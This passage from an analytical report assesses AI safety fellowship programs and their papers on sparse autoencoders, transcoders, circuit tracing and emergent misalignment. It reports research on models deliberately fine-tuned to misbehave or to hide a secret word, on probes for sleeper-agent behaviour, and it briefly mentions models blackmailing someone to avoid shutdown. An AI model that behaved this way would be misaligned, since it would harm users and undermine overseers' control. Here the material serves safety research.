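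A hand count might not be more accurate. In the first hundred or so rows of Rigg's spreadsheet, five papers have a MATS tag. But a paper on how a network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban doesn't have the tag, although MATS lists the paper and names a fellow among its authors.

Most of the uncertainty in these counts would be resolved if each program published a list of its papers, with the venue and the fellows who worked on each. MATS comes closest, since it names fellows separately from other authors, but it doesn't always give the venue.

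Even if the programs' share were 7%, other people would have written most of the field's papers. In 2026 the team could retrieve the text of 954 safety papers, and it found a link to a safety organization or funder on its list in only 150 of them.

### What would have appeared anyway

Fellows might have published some of their papers without the fellowship. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made the work much better.

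The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who ticks "possibly" may think the paper would most likely have come out anyway. The most common publication among these alumni was a LessWrong post, so many of the answers don't concern conference papers. People also find it hard to judge what they would have done otherwise, and those who liked the program enough to fill in its survey may give it too much credit.

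The number of papers a program adds must differ between fellows. Five of the eight in Nanda's summer 2025 group had little experience of interpretability when they started, and they would probably not have written an interpretability paper that year without him. Conmy and Engels had written several good ones before they joined his stream and would surely have kept publishing without it, though Nanda says they told him he still added a fair amount.

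According to MATS's own records, test scores, education and similar details in fellows' applications partly predicted who would publish. In pairs of one fellow who published and one who didn't, the predictions ranked the one who published higher 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. Those figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them.

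Someone else might also have found the same result without the program. Nanda points out that his fellows published the first paper on transcoders nine months before Anthropic's well-known work using them. The program brought the idea forward by nine months if Anthropic would have reached it anyway, and contributed more if Anthropic was building on the fellows' paper.

MATS is well placed to measure how much difference its program makes. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 other applicants. In two years, it could compare the publications of the waitlisted applicants with those of the fellows who only just got in. Some waitlisted applicants will have joined LASR Labs or another program by then, so MATS would need to count them separately.

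## What the sparse autoencoder papers tested and what their benchmarks measured

The paper counts don't show whether fellows worked on anything that matters for safety. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good place to check because research on them closely fits the critics' description of publishable work. An SAE takes fairly little compute to train, and anyone can show that a new version beats the old ones on a standard score. Between September 2024 and March 2025, fellows and their mentors released five SAE papers that later appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. If this kind of work displaced safety questions, we should see that in these papers.

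### The training objective, with numbers

In the standard early version of an SAE, training minimizes

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁,

averaged over many words, where *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

Here *x* is the model's activity at one word, *f* lists the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction, and λ is the penalty per unit of total strength, ‖*f*‖₁. Researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty almost to zero by making the columns long and the strengths tiny.

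Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if a word starts with S, and the second is 1 if the word is "short". Then "snake" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). Let λ be 0.1 and *b*_d be zero. An SAE with one feature for each concept, pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives both features a strength of 1 on "short". It rebuilds the activity exactly, so the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Leaving out the second feature would halve the penalty but add a squared error of 1, raising the loss to 1.1.

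The loss can be lower, though, if the second feature points halfway between the two concepts, along (0.71, 0.71), and the first stays off whenever the word is "short". One feature with a strength of 1.41 then rebuilds (1, 1) exactly, and the loss falls to 0.141. The loss on "snake" is 0.1 in both cases. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" no longer fires on "short".

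Many newer SAEs drop the λ term and limit the number of active features directly. Researchers call the average number of active features per word L0. These SAEs have the same problem, because using one feature on "short" instead of two still lowers L0.

### Features with holes in them

A LASR Labs team showed that this happens in real models. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one. To measure it they needed a concept for which they knew the right answer on every word, and they chose spelling. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and worked as follows:

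1. They showed the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word such as "dog". They recorded the model's activity at the new word.
2. For each letter they trained a probe on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. The probe's direction shows where in the activity the model stores "starts with S".
3. They looked for the SAE feature that did the same job as each probe. If adding a second feature clearly helped, as when one fired on capital L and another on lowercase l, they counted both.
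4. They collected the words that the probe got right but on which none of these features fired.
5. For each such word, they estimated how much switching off each of the other features would lower the model's score for the right letter, compared with its average score for the other 25. If one feature mattered far more than the rest and pointed partly in the probe's direction, they counted the word as absorbed.

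The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got right.

In one SAE, a feature that fired on most words starting with S did not fire on "short". Another feature, apparently just for the word "short", fired instead. It pointed only about a fifth as much in the S direction as the first feature but fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Switching it off affected the model's spelling far more than switching off any other feature. After the team removed the S part of its direction, switching it off made no significant difference.

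Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The team also made artificial data with four known concepts. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one concept occurred only together with another. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in that setup, so better tuning is unlikely to remove it.

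Finding words that start with S doesn't require an SAE, but the team argued that absorption matters for safety because people may want to rely on a feature to catch every instance of some behavior, such as deception. A feature for lying could fire on most lies but miss one kind that has its own feature. Researchers usually name a feature from the passages that activate it most, and those passages wouldn't reveal the gap. The team didn't test a deception feature, but the concern seems reasonable because absorption only requires that one concept implies another, as lying about test results implies lying.

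By December 2024 Nanda and two of his collaborators had posted a partial remedy. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an SAE that contains several smaller ones, like a Russian doll. Its training minimizes

*L* = Σₘ ‖*x* − (*W*_d⁽ᵐ⁾ *f*⁽ᵐ⁾ + *b*_d)‖² + α*L*_aux,

where *f*⁽ᵐ⁾ and *W*_d⁽ᵐ⁾ contain only the first *m* features and the sum runs over the sizes of the nested SAEs. *L*_aux is a standard extra term that revives features which never fire, and α is its weight. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, only the strongest activations in each batch of words survive, which keeps the SAE sparse without a λ term.

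In the example above, the smallest SAE might contain only the "starts with S" feature. If that feature fires on "short", the SAE rebuilds (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the feature stays off, the SAE rebuilds nothing and the error is 2. That increase of 1 is much larger than the 0.059 that absorption saved.

The researchers trained an SAE with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per word, and four smaller SAEs nested inside it. Its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the same type of SAE without the nesting. It explained 70% of the variation in the model's activity instead of 72%, so it was slightly worse by the usual measure, accuracy of reconstruction at a given sparsity. It also took about 50% longer to train.

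According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting doesn't ensure that a retrained SAE will learn the same useful features.

### Whether there is a right set of features

Absorption would be fixable if a good enough SAE could eventually list a model's real concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one could. The paper defines a set of features as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

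They tested completeness by training eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a transferred feature reduced the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE had been missing information. If the error grew, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now counted twice. They found features of both kinds. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had no similar feature. Adding all the new features from the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature SAE cut the error by almost 10%.

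To test whether features are atomic, meaning that they can't be split into smaller ones, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" used 2,304 features to describe the first SAE's 49,152. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given only the descriptions of the pieces picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

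SAEs merge features because they are trained to keep few features active at once. Three colors and three shapes make six concepts, but an SAE with room for nine features can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates one feature instead of two. Leask and colleagues concluded that no size of SAE gives a single correct list of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

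The result on completeness is more convincing than the one on uniqueness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may include something specific to Einstein that the pieces leave out. The evidence on uniqueness conflicts. When the researchers compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a close match. In separate work, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30% of features recurred when they retrained the same SAE from a different random start.

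*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of image-model SAEs with concepts that people had labeled, using pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. SAEs of moderate size had the most interpretable features, which supports the advice about size.

### What the SAEBench scores measure

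By late 2024 researchers had proposed many kinds of SAE, and most had judged their own designs by reconstruction and sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether those measures predicted anything useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, Pythia-160M, and scored each on eight metrics.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
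| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activity |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict where it fires |
| Sparse probing | How well one feature, or a few, can identify a known concept such as a person's profession |
| Feature absorption | How much of each first-letter concept has moved into other features |
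| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact (Paris is now in Japan) and leave others alone (Parisians still speak French) |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and keeps the rest |

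Loss recovered, a typical proxy score, is (*H*\* − *H*₀)/(*H*_orig − *H*₀), where *H*_orig is the model's normal prediction error, *H*₀ is its error when the activity at the SAE's layer is set to zero, and *H*\* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces that activity. If *H*_orig were 3, *H*₀ were 10 and *H*\* were 3.35, the SAE would score 0.95. The score does not measure whether the SAE's features have clear meanings.

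The usual proxies didn't reliably predict the other scores. At normal levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs had the best results on five of the eight scores, although several other kinds reconstructed the activity better. The original ReLU design was worst at reconstruction, yet with more than 200 active features per word it was best at identifying a concept from a single feature. Larger SAEs generally did better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs they did worse on absorption and on removing spurious correlations.

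SAEBench has weaknesses that matter for safety. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, which they kept to cover more kinds of use. An SAE that ranks high on SAEBench is therefore better than other SAEs, but may still be worse than a simpler method. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in removing spurious correlations also didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

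Unlearning is the only one of the eight tasks that deals directly with a dangerous capability. It was hard to measure because the model must have the knowledge before a test can detect its removal, and Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets. Small models make the benchmark quick to run, with the whole suite taking an hour or two per SAE on one graphics card after setup, but they have little dangerous knowledge or behavior to study.

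### SAEs against simpler methods

Comparing SAEs only with one another can't show whether they are worth using. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary methods of building probes. They expected SAEs to help most when training data was scarce or poor, because a probe that starts from meaningful features should have less to learn.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had run on the front page, whether a sentence was grammatical and whether an athlete played basketball. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a simple classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The paper compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the model's raw activations,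 from logistic regression to a small neural network.

For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to pick the best ordinary method, then scored it on separate test data, because picking by test score would have favored whichever side had more methods. They repeated the selection with SAE probes among the options. If SAEs were useful, adding them should have raised the final score.

With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs didn't help on average when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one answer rare, and they didn't beat logistic regression when it flipped up to half the labels. They often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but didn't fire at all on the French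 translation.

The paper also explains how an earlier comparison could have favored SAEs. An Anthropic team had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, but it combined information from every word of the text using a method that suits SAE features and not raw activity. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave only the SAE probes information from every word, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also received that information, through a method suited to them.

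SAEs had one real success, which was helping to find mislabeled sentences in a well-known dataset. A single feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and it often fired on sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical. Three large language models checked 1,000 of the labels, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of them. On those disputed sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. But the researchers also found mislabeled sentences with an ordinary probe once they looked for them, so the discovery didn't require an SAE.

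The same paper measured how much SAEs had improved by comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. This result is uncomfortable for people who had spent those months refining SAEs, including some of the paper's own authors.

Probing is only one use of SAEs, and the researchers note that even a model's true concepts, if someone could list them, might not improve a probe much. SAEs could be better than probes for finding things nobody thought to look for, since a probe needs labeled examples of something its user already has in mind.

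### What later checks found

In 2026 two groups examined how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are evaluated. One was Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), who report no funding beyond their own institutions, which include HSE University in Russia. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. Three of four modern designs, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts while explaining about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts.

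They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. If the standard scores measured real learning, these SAEs should have done badly. The best of them scored close to normal SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

That is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds. In the best-performing handicapped version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's activity typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these SAEs could learn a lot. SAEs with completely random directions explained only 58% of the variation, compared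 with 85% for normal ones, and did clearly worse on RAVEL. Their sparse probing scores are stronger evidence against SAEs. At one sparsity level, an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as a normal one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

The second check came from David Chanin, a member of the fellowship community who had led the absorption paper and helped write SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which MATS supported, audited six of the benchmark's scores. Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly to measure how much the results varied, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and compared them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

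The targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal benchmarks failed. When they deleted 500 features at a time, their scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if untrained SAEs were better. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, which contained the true concepts in the artificial data. At the standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using either benchmark's score.

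The most reliable score was a newer form of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* instead of the original five. Korznikov and colleagues used the original five, so the newer form might better separate real SAEs from random ones. Even that score distinguished similar SAEs poorly. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 measures reliably told them apart, and four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure reconstruction precisely, but it doesn't show whether the features are right. The scores meant to assess the features are often too noisy to show which of two similar designs is better.

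The two scores Chanin rejects are among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs had led, so the claim that these SAEs are better in general has less support than it had in 2025. The evidence that nesting reduces absorption still stands. Chanin didn't audit the absorption score, because it measures one specific flaw and doesn't rate SAEs overall. Other researchers are still working on replacements for the current scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, tests for features that mix several concepts or duplicate one another.

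### Did this work displace safety questions?

The acknowledgments in three of the five papers confirm a link to a fellowship program. For the other two, the link is that MATS lists some of the lead authors as fellows.

| Paper | Conference | Program | Stated link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025, after a 2024 workshop | LASR Labs, in acknowledgments | Features may miss cases of deception or bias |
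| Leask and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | MATS fellows led it; preprint has no acknowledgments | None |
| Bussmann and colleagues | ICML 2025 | MATS fellows among the authors; acknowledgments name no fellowship program | General, in the impact statement |
| Karvonen and colleagues | ICML 2025 | MATS, in acknowledgments | General, in the impact statement; one task on dangerous biology |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | ICML 2025 | MATS, in acknowledgments | Probes can detect safety-relevant properties and hidden "sleeper agent" behavior |

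These papers offer a good deal of support for the view that the programs pulled fellows toward publishable projects. Only the absorption paper makes a specific argument about how its result could affect safety. The Matryoshka and SAEBench papers say in their impact statements that understanding models could make AI safer and might also speed up its development, which would fit almost any interpretability paper. None of the five papers tested whether an SAE can catch a model deceiving someone.

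The order of the work also counts against the researchers. They produced eight SAE designs in about 14 months, and only afterwards broadly compared SAEs with simple methods. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of just two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. Researchers mainly interested in whether SAEs worked would probably have run that comparison earlier, before so many people tried to improve them. If two of SAEBench's scores were unsound, some of the later effort to raise them was wasted.

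The other reading is that these researchers found out what was wrong with SAEs, and the author lists support it. Nanda is an author of four of the five papers, including the one that proposed Matryoshka SAEs and the one that found SAEs no better than simple probes. Joseph Bloom is an author of three. Three people who later worked on SAEBench produced one of the two earlier negative results. If these researchers had only wanted publishable gains, they would have had little reason to test their own tool against logistic regression.

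The papers also built on each other's tests. The absorption measure became part of SAEBench, and the 113 datasets became the basis of its most reliable score. A group with no apparent connection to the programs then used SAEBench to question SAEs further. The benchmark made this criticism easier by giving critics a shared set of scores to challenge.

In January 2025, a month before the probing paper, a group outside the fellowships that included Christopher Potts of Stanford reported that prompting a model steered it better than an SAE did. Without the fellowships, the field would probably still have learned that SAEs often perform worse than simple methods. It might have taken longer to learn about absorption, because finding it required looking for cases where a feature should have fired but didn't.

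Safety researchers needed to know how far they could trust SAEs, which several AI companies were investing in, and on balance the absorption, canonical units and probing papers helped them find out. They could trust SAEs less than many had hoped, and they learned this early enough for it to be useful. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority a month after the probing paper appeared, and the fellowship programs later moved away from them too. The Matryoshka paper and SAEBench's rankings of SAE designs fit the critics' account better, since their value depends on whether SAEs are worth improving.

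The five papers did not establish whether SAEs would have done better on the behaviors that worry people most. DeepMind's team tried a safety-relevant probing task, and according to Chanin, its results agreed with the earlier negative findings. But that was only one task, and someone would have to run the same comparison on deception in a model capable of it.

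## What the papers on circuits and model behavior found, and who built on them

A circuit shows how a model gets from a question to an answer, which even a complete list of the model's features wouldn't show. SAEs are awkward tools for finding circuits, so some fellows built a better one. Others studied behavior that worries safety researchers more directly, such as models making up facts, turning malicious after a little bad training, or blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown.

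### How a transcoder works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between words. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each word separately, using thousands of neurons that respond nonlinearly to their input. An SAE can find features in an MLP's input and output, but it's hard to work out how the input features affect the output features. A typical feature involves many neurons, and how strongly each neuron responds depends on its other inputs. One feature's influence on another therefore changes from sentence to sentence, and describing it requires tracking thousands of neurons.

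Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing the MLP with something simpler. A transcoder looks like an SAE, but it learns to predict what comes out of an MLP from what goes in. Training one works as follows:

1. Run the model on a lot of text and record the MLP's input, *x*, and its output, MLP(*x*), at each word.
2. Turn the input into a long list of feature strengths, *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ).
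3. Use the features to predict the output, *ŷ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d.
4. Adjust the weights to minimize ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

Only the target differs from an SAE's, but that makes circuits much easier to find. Each feature now reads one direction from the MLP's input and writes one direction to its output. If *d*ᵢ is the direction that feature *i* writes, and *e*ⱼ is the direction that feature *j* reads in a later layer, then *i* contributes

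*z*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

to the input of *j*. Suppose *d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ is 0.6 and feature *j* needs an input above 1.5 to fire. When feature *i* has a strength of 3, it contributes 1.8 and *j* fires. When its strength is 2, it contributes 1.2 and *j* stays off. The strength depends on the text, but the 0.6 depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once and use it for every text. If attention carries the information from one word to another, the calculation also has to include what attention does to it on the way.

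The team trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They judged 41 of 50 transcoder features to be interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. That difference could easily be chance, so transcoders seem about as easy to understand as SAEs. They also seem much better for tracing circuits.

They also ran blind case studies, in which a researcher tried to work out what a feature responds to without first reading the text that activates it most. This is a harder test than naming a feature from its best examples, because the guess can be wrong. They then re-examined the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes phrases like "the war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and found details that earlier work had missed.

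None of this deals with a particular danger from AI, and the impact statement calls the work "foundational research". On its own, the paper fits the critics' description of a tidy methods project with a good comparison. Its importance for safety depends on how other people used transcoders.

### Anthropic's version and the fellows' software

Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, had suggested similar tools before, but the NeurIPS paper was the first to test transcoders thoroughly. Nine months after the preprint, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's method for graphing the steps a model takes toward a particular answer.

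They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. The prediction for the MLP in layer *n* adds up contributions from all the layers up to that point:

*ŷ*ₙ = Σₖ *W*_d(*k*→*n*) *z*ₖ, for *k* from 1 to *n*.

This makes circuits shorter. If the model carries the same concept through ten layers, one feature can do the work of ten.

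Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using up to 30 million features for Haiku. When they replaced the small model's MLPs with its largest set of transcoders, the most likely next word stayed the same about half the time. To leave out trivial cases, they ran this test only on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. A substitute that differs from the original this often isn't much use for explaining an answer, so for each prompt they add back the errors and hold the attention pattern fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly. They point out that the substitute and the original model could still reach the same output by different mechanisms.

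One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features for writing that word's first letter, and the paths meet at a feature for writing "DAG". The word "National" hardly matters in the graph. The researchers suspect that "National" affects where the model attends, which their method can't explain because it holds attention fixed. When they changed the strength of individual features, the model mostly reacted as the graphs predicted.

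Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behavior the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes often remain for someone to read.

Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic for building the graph is "essentially the same" as in the fellows' paper. So Anthropic did build on the fellows' work, which Nanda's remark about the nine-month head start had left open. Anthropic might still have worked out the same logic later on its own.

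*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026, found a flaw in the cross-layer version. The researchers built a toy model whose computation they knew. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the right answers but hid how the model had reached them. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Feature absorption in SAEs has a similar cause, since in both cases training favors explanations that use fewer active features, even if they misdescribe the model. The researchers found only preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models.

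Anthropic's method was hard for outsiders to use until its fellows Hanna and Piotrowski wrote the open-source version, released on May 29, 2025, two months after the original. Two of the method's developers, Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, mentored them, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software. A user enters a prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and gets a graph of the features behind the most likely next words. The user can then prune the graph and group features that seem to do the same thing.

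Earlier open-source tools required a whole dataset of prompts and worked on models of up to 2 billion parameters. This one handles 14 billion, partly by keeping much of the transcoder on disk until it is needed. People without a suitable computer can use it through a website, Neuronpedia. Like the original method, the software does not account for attention. Its graphs can also be hard to read when much of the answer comes from the transcoder's errors, which nobody can interpret.

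Within a year, one fellowship project had contributed to a company's main interpretability method and another had built on it. Programs that need results in a few months are good at this kind of contribution, because reimplementing a method that already works in a company's code is a well-defined task, and other researchers need the result. Whether it makes AI safer depends on whether those researchers use it to study dangerous behavior. The demonstrations that came with the release covered multi-step and multilingual reasoning.

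### How a model recognizes what it knows

When a user asks about a basketball player who doesn't exist, a chatbot can either make up a birthplace or reply that it doesn't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the model that determines which it does. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about each. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest.

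Using SAEs that Google had already trained, they calculated a score for every feature:

*s* = (share of known names on which it fires) − (share of unknown names on which it fires).

The researchers wanted features that worked for all four kinds of name, so they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four. A feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would count as 0.1. They chose the feature with the highest result for known names, then reversed the sign and repeated the process to find one for unknown names. The unknown-name feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature fired on the correct versions.

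The team then tested whether these features affected the model's behavior. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

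The SAEs came from the version of Gemma without chat training, but their features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing mechanism. The researchers traced part of this mechanism to certain attention components that normally retrieve facts about a name. The unknown-name feature makes them attend to the name less. The project built on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the NeurIPS 2024 paper on harmful requests by Nanda's fellows, and the two share an author.

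In their last experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that could predict wrong answers. The best one they found in an earlier small Gemma model also fires on news reports that say a cause is still unknown. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it told them apart about 73% of the time (an AUROC of 73.2), which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but too weak to rely on by itself.

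The search required knowing in advance which names the model recognized and which answers were wrong. Given the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, an ordinary probe using the same labels would probably work at least as well for detection. The evidence about causes is more valuable. The researchers give health care as an example of where accurate answers matter, but every chatbot company wants them too. The project addressed a real question about reliability, but it had little to do with catastrophe.

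### Models trained to misbehave

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained on narrowly harmful examples could start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, and experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected. It matters for safety because a company could accidentally damage a model's values while training it for something specific.

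The original experiments needed a large model, and many of the misbehaving model's answers made little sense. Two MATS fellows, Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, worked with colleagues to fix both problems using better training data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their models, which gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%, and shows the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. The paper's training sets include one of bad medical advice, one of risky financial advice and one that encourages people to take up extreme sports.

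They also got the effect with a very small change to the model. A common way to fine-tune a model cheaply, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest possible version, a weight matrix *W* becomes

*W* + *b a*ᵀ,

where *a* and *b* are single vectors. The addition can detect only one direction in the model's activity and write only one direction back. One such addition was enough to make a model broadly misaligned, which gives researchers a very short list of places to look for the cause. The smaller models also made this safety question about as convenient for a fellowship as the SAE questions already were.

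Soligo and Turner went on to write *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda, which appeared at ICLR 2026. Its title refers to the puzzle of why a model trained only on bad medical advice becomes misaligned more broadly, when it might be expected to learn only to give bad medical advice. Later work on the subject, such as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), cites the paper.

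Other researchers doubt that the phenomenon is robust. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect, but it was very sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that improvement came from the length of the responses. When the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly switch models between good and bad behavior. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, which is a problem for anyone hoping to detect misalignment by looking inside a model.

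A MATS project found a different reason to be careful with models like these. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activity of 33 model organisms with that of the same models before the special training. Twenty of the 33 had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to love cats. The procedure was simple:

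1. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the special training.
2. At each of the first five words or word pieces, they subtracted the original model's activity from the altered model's and averaged the result. Call this average difference *δ*.
3. They inserted *δ* into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and noted which words came out.
4. They added a multiple of *δ* to the altered model's activity while it answered ordinary requests.

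The difference showed what each model had been trained on. When the team asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added *δ*, the model started writing about "a cozy cat coffee". The model trained on financial advice began producing text that urged people to buy high-growth stocks.

The researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned, so that they wouldn't have to judge this by eye. A second AI model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

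| What the agent had | Roughly right (2 or more) | Mostly right (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activity differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues took these numbers as a warning, even though they look like a success for interpretability. If the special training is so easy to read from random text, the test models may be much easier to investigate than models that pick up bad behavior in ordinary training. They suspected overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so a model can do better on them by representing that subject all the time.

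They checked this by resetting the model's activity along *δ* to its original value and leaving everything else alone:

*h*_new = *P h*_original + (*I* − *P*) *h*_altered, with *P* = *δδ*ᵀ/‖*δ*‖².

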